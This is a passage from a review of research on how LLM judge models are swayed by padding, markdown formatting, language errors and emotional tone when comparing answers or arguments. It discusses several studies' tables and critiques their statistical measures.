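Five judge models from 2024 and 2025 compared the pairs under three prompts. The plain prompt asked for a verdict with reasons, and the second required a step-by-step analysis first. The third combined that analysis with scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Soumik ran this combined prompt with each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The table shows each judge's signed bias score for padding and the share of complete answers it recognized. A positive bias score means the judge preferred the longer answer.

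| Judge model | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, step by step | Padding, combined prompt | Complete answer preferred, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Under the plain prompt, three judges preferred the padded answers, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. (A summary line at the start of the paper's results has all five models preferring the shorter answers. It contradicts the detailed figures and seems to be left over from an earlier analysis that confused an answer's position with its length.)

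GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 almost always chose the complete answer over the truncated one, which suggests that their lack of a net preference for longer answers does not come from ignoring how much an answer covers. The test is less informative about the other three judges, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also have scored 100%. It is also an easy test, since an answer that breaks off after two fifths of its length is visibly unfinished.

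Soumik has only thin evidence for describing Claude Sonnet 4 as preferring concise answers. The model's score of −0.12 in 50 pairs means that the shorter answer won 6 more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance unless the judge called nearly all the other pairs ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead of 12 pairs for the longer answers is borderline if ties were rare. The leads of 22 pairs for Llama 3.3-70B and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro are much harder to attribute to chance.

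Sixteen of the 50 pairs also do not test padding, because the version meant to be longer came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and counted a preference for whichever answer was longer, so the score is still a fair measure of preference for length. For the other 34 pairs, the claim that the padding was worthless rests on the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the study's human check covered a different cue.

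More careful prompting did not help. Asking for a step-by-step analysis raised the padding score for four judges and left the fifth unchanged. Under the combined prompt, all five scores were positive, and GPT-4o, which had slightly preferred shorter answers, scored +0.28. Perhaps a judge asked to list an answer's merits finds more to list in a longer answer. The combined prompt also awards points for completeness and depth, which encourages the judge to reward elaboration, but the step-by-step prompt has no such criteria, so this can't be the whole explanation.

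The same combined prompt brought three of the judges significantly closer to human preferences on a separate set of 400 chatbot comparisons, with Claude Sonnet 4 rising from 58.0% agreement to 69.5%. A prompt can therefore bring a judge closer to human preferences while making it more susceptible to padding. Part of the improvement could come from the increased preference for length if the human raters in that set also liked longer replies, but Soumik's data are not enough to confirm this.

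All of these verdicts came from direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues found that judges changed their preferences far more often in direct comparisons than when they scored replies separately, so a judge that scores one argument at a time may be less sensitive to padding than the table suggests.

A more complete argument would be one that gives a further reason or deals with an objection. Soumik's pairs vary padding and completeness separately, but they are mostly other kinds of text. The debates of Khan and colleagues consist of real arguments, but their word limits change padding and completeness together. An experiment could separate the two in real arguments by padding one copy of an argument and adding a reason to another, with both copies the same length.

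### Formatting is a different cue from fluency

Soumik found the largest effect for formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a notation that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. All five judges preferred markdown on average, though GPT-4o only slightly. The table gives the signed scores, averaged over both orders, for all five topics together and for two separately. The last column comes from a human check on 30 of the pairs.

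| Judge model | All topics | Maths and reasoning | Creative writing | Markdown preferred in the 30 checked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

In the human check, two annotators, Soumik and one volunteer, picked the answer they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. The check is too small to measure precisely how much people like markdown, but it makes it unlikely that readers in general share the two Gemini models' near-unanimous preference for it.

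The human figures also contain no ties, whereas the model judges could declare them, and this affects the comparison for one model. Llama 3.3-70B preferred markdown in 73% of the pairs, preferred prose in 3% and tied the rest, so it chose markdown in about 96% of the pairs where it stated a preference. GPT-4o chose markdown in 57% of such pairs, the same rate as the two annotators.

Soumik calls this preference a style bias, but that term is broader than what the experiment tested. Formatting is the arrangement of text on the page, and it can conflict with fluency, which is a quality of sentences. Rewritten as bullet points, the argument about Mill Road might read "Limit: 30 km/h", "Eleven crashes last year" and "Half the stopping distance". That version is easy to scan, but it lacks the words that connect the reasons with the proposal. A judge that preferred it would be rewarding the layout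 even though the prose was less fluent.

The results by topic are another reason for caution in applying the findings to arguments. Markdown was most popular for technical and factual answers, where a list or a block of code may help the reader, and least popular for creative writing, though each figure rests on only ten questions. Nobody in this study judged essays or debate posts. These are usually written in paragraphs, so the preference for markdown might be weaker there than for a solution to a maths problem.

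Step-by-step prompting reduced the models' preference for markdown, although it had increased their preference for padding. The markdown score fell from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Language errors and factual errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance* (not the 2026 study of research papers with nearly the same title), compared the effects of language mistakes and factual mistakes. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six ways. One answer was correct and well written. Another had one minor factual error, a third had several minor ones, and a fourth had several major ones. The last two were factually correct but written in the style of an English learner, either an advanced one who makes spelling mistakes or an intermediate one who makes grammar mistakes. Each type of answer had versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu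 and Aji read all the answers and edited those that did not fit their description.

They then had 377 crowdworkers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compare the versions in pairs. The Elo ratings for some of the versions are below. Each version was about 100 words long unless marked otherwise.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
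|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

Both judge models rated answers with major factual errors above correct answers with bad grammar. The major errors were obvious. One answer to a question about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a combination of yoga and flute-playing. The experts rated the correct answers with bad grammar much higher than those with major errors. Crowdworkers rated the two about the same, and Wu and Aji conclude that the crowdworkers did little fact-checking.

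Length also outweighed accuracy to some extent. GPT-4, Claude-1 and the crowdworkers all preferred a 100-word answer with several minor errors to a correct answer half as long. The experts rated the two almost equally. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 sometimes identified the factual errors in a long answer in its explanation but still chose that answer over a short correct one.

The order of the ratings in each column is more reliable than the size of the gaps. Every version started at about 1000 points and moved up or down with each comparison. GPT-4 judged all 5,280 comparisons, but the experts judged only 200, about 33 for each version, so their ratings had less chance to spread. Human raters also declared more ties. Grammar mistakes lowered the rating by 711 points with GPT-4 and by 54 with the experts, but for both reasons these figures exaggerate the difference between them. GPT-4 and the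 experts also ranked bad grammar and major factual errors in opposite orders, and that reversal does not depend on the spread.

The prompt asked the judge models to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. A longer answer usually has more detail, so the preference for length partly followed the instructions. The prompt did not list grammar, so it could count only indirectly, for instance if mistakes made an answer harder to follow. Some of the learner answers were hard to follow, including one that advised readers to "get with plenty sleep". GPT-4 also wrote the learner answers from scratch instead of rewriting the well-written ones, so the two sets differ somewhat in what they recommend. This makes the experiment a less exact test of fluency than one that compared two versions of the same text.

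Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. The table shows how many rating points GPT-4 took off a correct answer for being short or ungrammatical, depending on what it was asked to judge.

| What GPT-4 had to judge | Cost of halving the length | Cost of grammar mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 386 | 711 |
| Accuracy only | 42 | 182 |
| Helpfulness only | 375 | 476 |
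| Language only | 216 | 855 |

When GPT-4 judged only accuracy, the penalty for short answers almost disappeared. Correct answers with bad grammar also rose above answers with major factual errors, with 1018 points to 794. Bad grammar still lowered scores by 182 points, which is hard to justify in full, though ungrammatical sentences can be unclear. The narrower question did not help crowdworkers, who still rated short answers with major errors (955) about as accurate as short correct ones (963).

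The test's definition of accuracy included logical consistency as well as factual correctness, so its accuracy ratings are closer to a measure of cogency than overall ratings would be. The result gives some reason to think that length would influence a model judge less if it were asked only how well the reasons support the conclusion, rather than which argument is better. However, the test used only one model, from 2023, and answers that were mostly lists of facts and advice.

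### Spelling and sentence structure in scored responses

Later results suggest that language models don't always penalize poor language. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an LLM-based system that scores students' written responses one at a time. The researchers added spelling errors at increasing rates. The effect on the average score was very small or negligible until about 30% of the characters were wrong, a rate at which most words contain a mistake, and was small at 35%.

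The same study changed the sentence structure while keeping the number of words roughly constant. The original responses had an average reading grade level of 10.5, suited to readers in about the tenth year of school, and one altered set averaged 4.7. The scores for the two sets differed by a Cohen's *d* of 0.09, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the complexity of the prose had almost no influence on the average score within this range.

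These figures describe one scoring system, tested by the people responsible for it, whose aims included making it robust so that students could write without worrying about spelling. An average can also stay the same while individual scores move up and down. The spelling results contradict Wu and Aji less directly than they may seem to, because GPT-4 had penalized spelling mistakes much less than grammar mistakes (269 points against 711). The simulations show that a system designed to score particular content can disregard misspelled words, but not that a general-purpose judge model would do the same when asked which of two essays is stronger.

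### Rewritten research ideas

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, used texts that are more like arguments. They extracted 600 research ideas, in fields from biology to economics, from papers at two machine learning conferences. These ideas state a problem, propose a method and give some reason to expect the method to work. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each idea in 15 ways. Some rewrites were meant to change only the presentation, for example by paraphrasing, removing rhetoric or adding words. Others changed the substance by removing the supporting detail, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful information.

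Two annotators checked whether the rewrites had followed instructions to leave the content alone. Of 40 wordier versions, 92.5% preserved the scientific substance and 90% seemed equal in quality to the original. Paraphrases did slightly better, at 97.5% and 95%. Since the annotators thought about one in ten wordier versions was better or worse than the original, a judge that scores those versions differently is not necessarily making a mistake.

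Six judge models scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. Ji and colleagues measured the influence of presentation with a Style Bias Index, the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled idea and the score of its paraphrase. Their formula also subtracts the rhetoric-free version's score from both, but these terms cancel out. Comparing one rewrite with another is sensible for the same reason as in *RATE*.

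A second measure, the Substance Recognition Rate, is the share of pairs in which the judge gave a higher score to the idea with better substance. Equal scores count as failures. The table shows both measures for judges that saw only the idea, without related literature.

| Judge model | Style Bias Index (lower is better) | Substance Recognition Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 | 51% |
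| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.35 | 2% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.49 | 16% |
| AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B | 0.48 | 45% |

Models that reacted less to presentation were not necessarily better at recognizing substance. Qwen3.5-27B reacted least to presentation but recognized better substance only about half the time. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B reacted more to presentation and was the best at recognizing substance. A low index can also be misleading. When OpenReviewer, a model trained to write scientific reviews, received a fixed set of papers from the same field as background, its index fell to 0.08 and its recognition rate fell to zero, because it gave almost every version the same score. Soumik's truncated answers guard against the same misreading, since a judge whose scores did not depend on the answer at all would also show no preference for padding.

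The index probably overstates the bias. It counts absolute differences, so a judge whose scores vary at random gets a positive index even if presentation has no effect. Ji and colleagues did not subtract a repeat rate, as Lukassen and colleagues do. The index also cannot show whether a judge scored the wordier version higher or lower.

Another problem is that the overall index includes clarity. A wordy text may really be less clear than a concise one, and should then get a lower clarity score. For the four general-purpose judges, presentation affected clarity most, with an average difference of 1.19 points, followed by feasibility with 0.70. If the overall index of 0.57 for these judges is a simple average of the five scores, novelty, significance and rigour moved by only about 0.3 points on average. The shift in feasibility is more troubling than the shift in clarity, because rewording a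 method does not make it more or less workable.

Warning the judges about style did not solve the problem. When Ji and colleagues prompted them to consider the influence of style before scoring, the average index for the general-purpose judges went from 0.57 to 0.58. Recognition of substance improved slightly, from 50% to 55%.

Small shifts can matter when only the best texts are selected. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas and compared the top of the list before and after changing how the ideas were presented. Membership changed by 4.6% in the top five and by 15.9% in the top 30. Some of this turnover would presumably occur even if a judge scored the same texts twice, because many ideas near the cutoff have almost equal scores.

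## Experiments that change emotional tone

Emotional appeal can legitimately make an argument more convincing, so it helps to compare a judge model's reaction to it with people's. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, raised and lowered the emotion in real arguments and asked human readers and 11 language models which arguments were more convincing, rather than which were stronger.

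### Calmer and more emotional versions of real arguments

Chen and Eger collected 250 pairs of arguments, 50 from each of five sources. The first two were sets of British parliamentary debates, one on bills about animals and parental leave and the other on wars and refugees. The third was a set of German parliamentary debates on wars and refugees. The fourth was the English debate website whose texts Wachsmuth and colleagues had scored, and the fifth was a collection of German arguments for simple statements, such as that sharks can get cancer.

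Chen and Eger chose pairs of arguments that took the same side on the same topic but gave different reasons. In each pair, one argument seemed emotional and the other plain. GPT-4o then wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the plain one, with instructions to keep the style and length similar.

Three crowdworkers compared 50 of the rewrites with their originals to check that the content had stayed the same. The average rating was 4.5 out of 5, where 5 meant that only the style or tone differed and 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in detail.

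Those minor differences can matter. In one example, a British politician says that an association of Ukrainians "has received millions in donations", while the calmer version has only "financial contributions". In another, the plain version of a German argument includes the claim that scientists have already found cancer in sharks. The emotional version replaces this claim with a lament that even the kings of the oceans are not safe from such a cruel disease. Chen and Eger present the speech as a case where emotion helped and the shark argument as one where it hurt, but the missing evidence may explain part of both results.

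Chen and Eger had readers compare each version of an argument with the other argument in the pair, never with its own rewrite. Readers who see an argument beside its rewrite will notice that the two differ mainly in emotion, and may then answer according to a general belief about whether emotion should count. However, Chen and Eger's design makes the test less sensitive. If one argument in the pair is much stronger, a change in tone may affect how convincing an argument seems without changing which one readers choose.

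### Three rates, and one instance worked through

Each instance has four comparisons, one of the original pair and three of altered pairs. All three alterations make the emotional argument less emotional relative to the plain one. A case counts as *positive* if the reader's verdict then moves towards the plain argument, because emotion and convincingness have changed in the same direction. It is *negative* if the verdict moves towards the emotional argument, and *consistent* if the verdict stays the same. An invented reader might answer as follows.

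| Pair | Verdict | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Both arguments as written | Emotional argument wins | (starting point) |
| Emotional argument made calmer | Tie | Positive |
| Plain argument made more emotional | Emotional argument wins | Consistent |
| Both changed | Plain argument wins | Positive |

This instance is two-thirds positive, one-third consistent and not negative at all. For each category, the rate is the average of these shares over all *n* instances:

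Rate = (1/*n*) Σ (*C*ᵢ / 3),

where *C*ᵢ is the number of altered pairs in instance *i* that fall into the category. The consistency, positivity and negativity rates add up to 100%.

### How people's verdicts changed

Five people, a mix of students and crowdworkers, judged each pair. They kept their original verdict in roughly 54 to 62% of cases, depending on the source. In the parliamentary debates, emotion helped an average of 8 percentage points more often than it hurt. On the debate website, it helped and hurt about equally often (18% each). In the German arguments about simple statements, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that these topics call for factual evidence, so emotion helps less or even hurts.

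Chen and Eger's overall conclusion, that emotion helps more often than it hurts, depends heavily on the choice of sources, three of which were parliamentary. Averaged over all five sources, the difference is only about 2 points. The parliamentary result may itself come mostly from the British debates. For the German debates, Chen and Eger report a consistency rate of 60% and a positivity rate of 20%, which leaves about 20% for negative cases, so emotion helped about as often as it hurt.

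The way the rates count changes is a bigger problem. If a reader first prefers the emotional argument, the verdict can only change towards the plain one, so every change counts as positive. If the reader first prefers the plain argument, every change counts as negative. Random changes can therefore look like an effect of emotion. Suppose emotion has no influence, and readers first prefer the emotional argument in 60 of 100 pairs and the plain one in the other 40. If they change 40% of their verdicts at random, 24 changes will be positive and 16 negative, an 8-point difference like the one in the parliamentary debates.

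The study doesn't show how many of the changes were random, because readers did not judge the same pair twice. All five readers gave the same verdict on convincingness for only 10% of pairs, so some of the verdicts that changed would presumably have changed without any difference in emotion. The consistency rate is therefore better read as a minimum.

A paraphrase that kept the emotion constant would have provided a baseline, as it did for Ji and colleagues. The paraphrases would also need to be checked for added emotion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays edited by language models contained more emotional words than the human drafts, whichever model did the editing. The same tendency could affect experiments on length or polish that use a model to rewrite the text.

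Chen and Eger's design partly controls for a general preference for GPT-4o's prose. When only one argument in a pair is rewritten, such a preference would favour that argument, whether it is the emotional or the plain one. The two effects should roughly cancel out over the three altered pairs.

The readers also judged which argument in each pair evoked stronger emotions in them. By their judgments, GPT-4o changed the emotion in the intended direction in all five sources. But in the German arguments about simple statements, readers found the supposedly plain arguments more moving than the supposedly emotional ones even before the rewriting. GPT-4o then made the plain arguments much more emotional (from 0.08 to 0.76 on a scale based on the readers' choices) and the emotional ones only slightly less so (from −0.38 to −0.46). The negative result for this source is therefore mainly evidence about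 adding strong emotion to factual reasoning.

### Models match the averages but not the individual verdicts

The 11 models came from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and ranged from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4o. Chen and Eger used three prompts to ask each model the question the human readers had answered, and took the majority verdict from five runs.

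On average, the models responded similarly to the human readers. They kept their original verdict in about 48 to 68% of cases, and emotion helped more often than it hurt for ten of the 11 models, all except Qwen2.5-7B. These averages combine all five sources, so they don't show whether the models, like the human readers, responded differently to parliamentary speeches and to arguments about sharks.

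Agreement on individual cases was poor. Chen and Eger measured it with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three categories. Each F1 score combines how often the model is right when it chooses a category with the share of that category's true cases it finds, and 1 is a perfect match. Even with each model's best prompt, macro F1 ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 (the paper's text gives the lowest as 0.32, but its table includes lower values). GPT-4o, one of the best performers, scored 0.41 in English and 0.45 in German at matching whether emotion had helped, hurt or made no difference.

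A model can match the human averages exactly and still score this badly. Suppose people's verdicts are consistent in 60 of 100 cases, positive in 24 and negative in 16, and a model's verdicts have the same distribution. If the model's verdicts are otherwise unrelated to people's, the two will agree on only about 44 cases, and the macro F1 will be 0.33. GPT-4o did only slightly better.

Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels, which are majority votes. In 22% of pairs, no verdict on convincingness received three of the five votes, so even a model that judged like a typical reader would have an agreement score well below 1.

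A judge that is right only on average could give a reasonable estimate of whether emotional speeches tend to be more convincing, but it couldn't be relied on to rank particular essays. Subtracting an average emotion effect from its ratings wouldn't improve the rankings, because the average effect was already close to the human one.

The wording of the prompt changed the direction of the effect for two models. One prompt contained a sample answer that chose argument 2 because it had more statistics, while argument 1 contained "logical fallacies". With this prompt, emotion hurt more often than it helped for GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Chen and Eger suggest that the example may have led these models to treat emotion as a fallacy. Another prompt contained a sample answer that chose argument 1 because it evoked empathy, so the two sample answers differed in which argument they chose as well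 as in their reasons. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, gave similar results under all three prompts.

### Sad, angry and fearful answers to factual questions

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect, with judges biased against emotional answers. Their framework, CALM, tests judge models for 12 kinds of bias. The test of emotional tone used 500 maths and science questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each, then rewrote one of them to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Six judge models compared the two answers before and after the rewrite.

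The *robustness rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same. The four emotion columns show the rate when the better answer was rewritten. The last column is a baseline in which the judge saw the same unaltered pair twice.

| Judge model | Cheerful | Sad | Angry | Fearful | Worse answer rewritten, all four tones | Nothing rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.3% | 65.9% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 91.0–94.6% | 99.8% |
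| GPT-4-Turbo | 68.2% | 27.1% | 36.6% | 25.4% | 88.8–92.1% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 34.3% | 24.3% | 35.5% | 97.0–98.7% | 99.8% |
| GLM-4 | 77.0% | 30.6% | 38.0% | 27.1% | 90.5–95.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.9% | 25.9% | 25.6% | 26.0% | 97.0–97.6% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 72.6% | 30.7% | 28.3% | 23.8% | 87.1–92.9% | 99.4% |

When the better answer was given a sad, angry or fearful tone, five of the six judges changed their verdict in more than 60% of cases. Random variation cannot explain this, because the judges almost never changed a verdict on unaltered text. A cheerful tone had less effect, changing between 20% and 39% of verdicts. Averaged over the six judges, the share of verdicts that stayed the same was nearly equal for fear, sadness and anger (34%, 36% and 36%), although Ye and colleagues describe fear as having the largest effect.

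Rewriting the worse answer changed few verdicts, which is consistent with a penalty for emotion. The overall robustness rates are misleading because they combine results for the worse and better answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rate of 66%, for example, averages rates of around 97% when the worse answer was rewritten and much lower rates when the better answer was rewritten.

In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the question was whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page between "lever" and "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the more formal of two correct answers. When that answer was rewritten in an angry tone, ending with "Get it right!", the model chose the other one. Its explanation still described the angry answer as more direct and "technically precise", but criticized its confrontational tone.

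That objection is reasonable if the judge is rating helpfulness, which it lists as a criterion along with relevance, accuracy and depth. The rewrite insults the person who asked, so it changes more than the writer's mood. The verdict is harder to defend as a judgment of argument strength. A worse problem is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, missed an error in the preferred answer. The answer reaches the right conclusion but says that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before both "litter" and "lever". Claude praised the explanation as accurate before the rewrite and commented only on the tone after it.

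Both experiments tested GPT-4o, in versions released three months apart. In CALM, its judgments shifted against most of the sad, angry and fearful answers. In Chen and Eger's study, most of its judgments stayed the same, and emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt. A model's reaction to emotion therefore seems to depend on the text and the instructions as well as on the model. Chen and Eger asked which argument was more convincing, so emotional appeal could count in an argument's favor.

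The emotion may also have suited the subject better in their study, since grief and outrage are natural in a speech about war refugees but strange in the solution to a maths problem. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) object on similar grounds to treating every emotional appeal as a fallacy, because fear is justified if the house is burning. The penalties in CALM may therefore be larger than they would be for arguments whose emotion fits the topic. They are more relevant to arguments like the emotional version of the Mill Road example, where "thank heaven" adds feeling to a fact about stopping distances.

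### Emotional wording makes fallacies harder for people to identify

Readers can be worse at spotting the flaw in an emotional version of an argument even when they find it as convincing as the original. Chen, Greschner and their co-authors tested this with human readers only. They took 200 short arguments containing one of five common fallacies, such as attacking the opponent or generalizing from too few cases. Four language models wrote 800 emotional versions by adding a personal story, a vivid image or loaded words. Three people read each argument, named any fallacy they saw and rated how convincing the argument was.

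The share of arguments that readers recognized as fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%. Their macro F1 for naming the right fallacy fell from 0.56 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. Convincingness ratings rose by only 0.04 standard deviations on average. A study that measured only convincingness would have missed most of the effect on readers' reasoning.

Added material doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because loaded words changed the length least but lowered the F1 score to 0.473, about as much as adding a story did (0.468). Some of the rewrites may have changed the fallacy itself. In an earlier check of a larger group of models and methods, the original faulty reasoning survived in 89% of cases. The test also contained no sound arguments, so the small fall in the share labelled fallacious could mean that emotion made readers less suspicious in general rather than worse at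 telling good arguments from bad.

The same design would work for judge models. Researchers could ask a judge to find the flaw in a calm and an emotional version of the same argument. This would test whether emotion interferes with its assessment of the reasons, without asking it to decide how much emotional appeal should count.

### Separating one emotion from another

The judge models in Chen and Eger's study and in CALM date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may react differently. Chen and Eger also measured only the overall strength of emotion. If joy made arguments more convincing and anger made them less so, the two effects could cancel out in their rates. They cite earlier research on German arguments in which joy and pride were associated with higher convincingness ratings and anger with lower ones.

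CALM separates four emotions, but its labels record the emotion the rewriting model was told to express, which may not be the one readers perceive. When Chen and colleagues asked language models to express a particular emotion in an argument, human annotators perceived a different one in 74% of cases. Some of CALM's fearful answers may therefore have read as sad or odd, which could be one reason three of its four emotions had such similar effects. Neither experiment tested warmth. CALM's cheerful tone comes closest, but a writer can be cheerful without showing concern for the reader.

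A newer paper, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests "sentiment" as one of seven possible biases, but the positive version of its answers adds neutral, scholarly terms. This raised the scores of one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, by no more than 0.34 points on a ten-point scale in any of nine sets of questions. The result provides some evidence about the effect of academic wording, but little about the effect of joy or fear.

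Research on moral judgment suggests that it would be worthwhile to test emotions separately. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), anger and disgust consistently lowered language models' ratings of how morally acceptable something was. Neither emotion had a consistent effect on human annotators, whose average responses to anger ranged from a drop of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.6. Remorse, also a negative emotion, raised the ratings of both models and people. If argument ratings follow a similar pattern, a model could agree with people about one negative emotion and disagree about another, and a single measure of emotional intensity would not show this difference.

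## Correlations between style and ratings in unaltered text

Most of the experiments so far relied on rewriting texts, and many of the rewrites changed more than intended. Researchers can avoid this problem by checking whether longer, more hedged or more emotional texts tend to receive higher ratings when left unaltered. This method works with thousands of texts at once, and the cues appear at the strengths that writers actually use.

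Style and content vary together in unaltered text. As in Khan and colleagues' debates, a longer argument may win because it contains more reasons or evidence. Suppose the longer of two arguments is stronger in 60 of 100 pairs, and a judge always picks the stronger one. That judge will choose the longer argument 60% of the time even though length doesn't influence its verdicts. A judge that chose the longer argument only half the time would make mistakes, possibly because it penalizes length.

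To separate style from quality, researchers need an independent measure of quality. Most use human ratings, which style may also influence.

### Comparisons with people's preference for length

In the first experiment in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that a small open-weight model had written to three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the gap in length was large. This experiment had no human comparison, and Saito and colleagues point out that the longer answers may simply have been better.

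They therefore turned to a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, in which a person had chosen the more helpful of two versions. People tended to choose the longer version too. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged the same pairs, and Saito and colleagues counted every disagreement with the person as an error. They defined verbosity bias as

P(error | person chose the shorter) − P(error | person chose the longer).

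GPT-4 scored 0.328, meaning that its error rate was 33 percentage points higher when the person had chosen the shorter version. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

This definition can make a fair judge look biased, because people make mistakes and the dataset has only one human choice per pair. Suppose the longer version is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and people pick the wrong version 20% of the time, whatever its length. They will choose the longer version in 62 pairs (6 of them wrongly) and the shorter one in 38 (14 of them wrongly). A judge that always picks the better version then has an "error" rate of 14/38, or 37%, where people chose the shorter version and 6/62, or 10%, where they chose the longer. Its bias score is +0.27, not far below GPT-4's. The difference between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores is better evidence of a preference for length. A judge's own random mistakes lower its score, so GPT-3.5's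 higher score is hard to explain unless it preferred length more than GPT-4 did.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler measure of length preference: the share of comparisons that the longer answer wins, where 0.5 means no preference. Thirty language models answered questions about health, finance and local culture in ten Indian languages. GPT-4 and three native speakers compared each pair of answers, with the speakers' verdict decided by majority. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and the human annotators favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. The preference weakened when the gap exceeded 100 words, perhaps because very long answers in these languages contained gibberish.

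GPT-4 therefore appears more biased than people in one study and slightly less biased in the other. Different definitions of bias account for part of the conflict. Suppose a judge and a person each choose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and disagree on 20, half in each direction. The judge and the person have identical preferences by Watts and colleagues' definition, but by Saito and colleagues' definition the judge has a bias of 10/40 − 10/60, or +0.08. The handling of ties may also matter, since GPT-4 declared fewer ties than the annotators did.

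Both studies suggest that human raters normally have some preference for longer text, so a judge model that agrees with people should have one too. However, neither study used arguments or established how often the longer answer was better.

### Near-zero correlations in 2026

A much larger study seems to show that judge models have lost this preference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, from Mixtral 8x22B (April 2024) to early-2026 models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges compared pairs of chatbot replies from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, and saw each pair in both orders.

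Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the Pearson correlation between the difference in length (reply A minus reply B) and the verdict. A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The judges' correlations ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103 (GPT-4o-mini), with a median of 0.003. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over two generations of models. They recommend giving length bias less attention when validating judges, at least with standard prompts for pairwise comparison.

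Norman and colleagues contrast their correlations with the "20–40% variance" reported in 2023, but a correlation must be squared to give a share of variance. A correlation of 0.0103 therefore corresponds to about 0.01% of variance, while shares of 20 to 40% correspond to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.63. On the same scale, the apparent decline is even larger. It is still unclear whether the two figures measure the same thing, since Wu and Aji, whom Norman and colleagues cite for the earlier effects, reported Elo ratings. None of the 21 judges dates from 2023, so there is no correlation for an older model calculated in the same way.

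The correlations are also suspiciously small. With MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction (1/√2391), so a judge that chose at random would usually show a correlation further from zero than most of these 21 models do. Unbiased judges would still show this chance variation, so something else must have reduced it.

One possibility is a mistake in combining the two orders. Suppose a judge always picks the longer reply, and a pair has replies of 300 and 200 words.

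| | 300-word reply first | 200-word reply first | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict (+1 if the first reply wins, −1 if the second wins) | +1 | −1 | |
| Length difference, recalculated after the swap | +100 | −100 | |
| Verdict × length difference | +100 | +100 | +200 |
| Length difference, left as it was before the swap | +100 | +100 | |
| Verdict × length difference | +100 | −100 | 0 |

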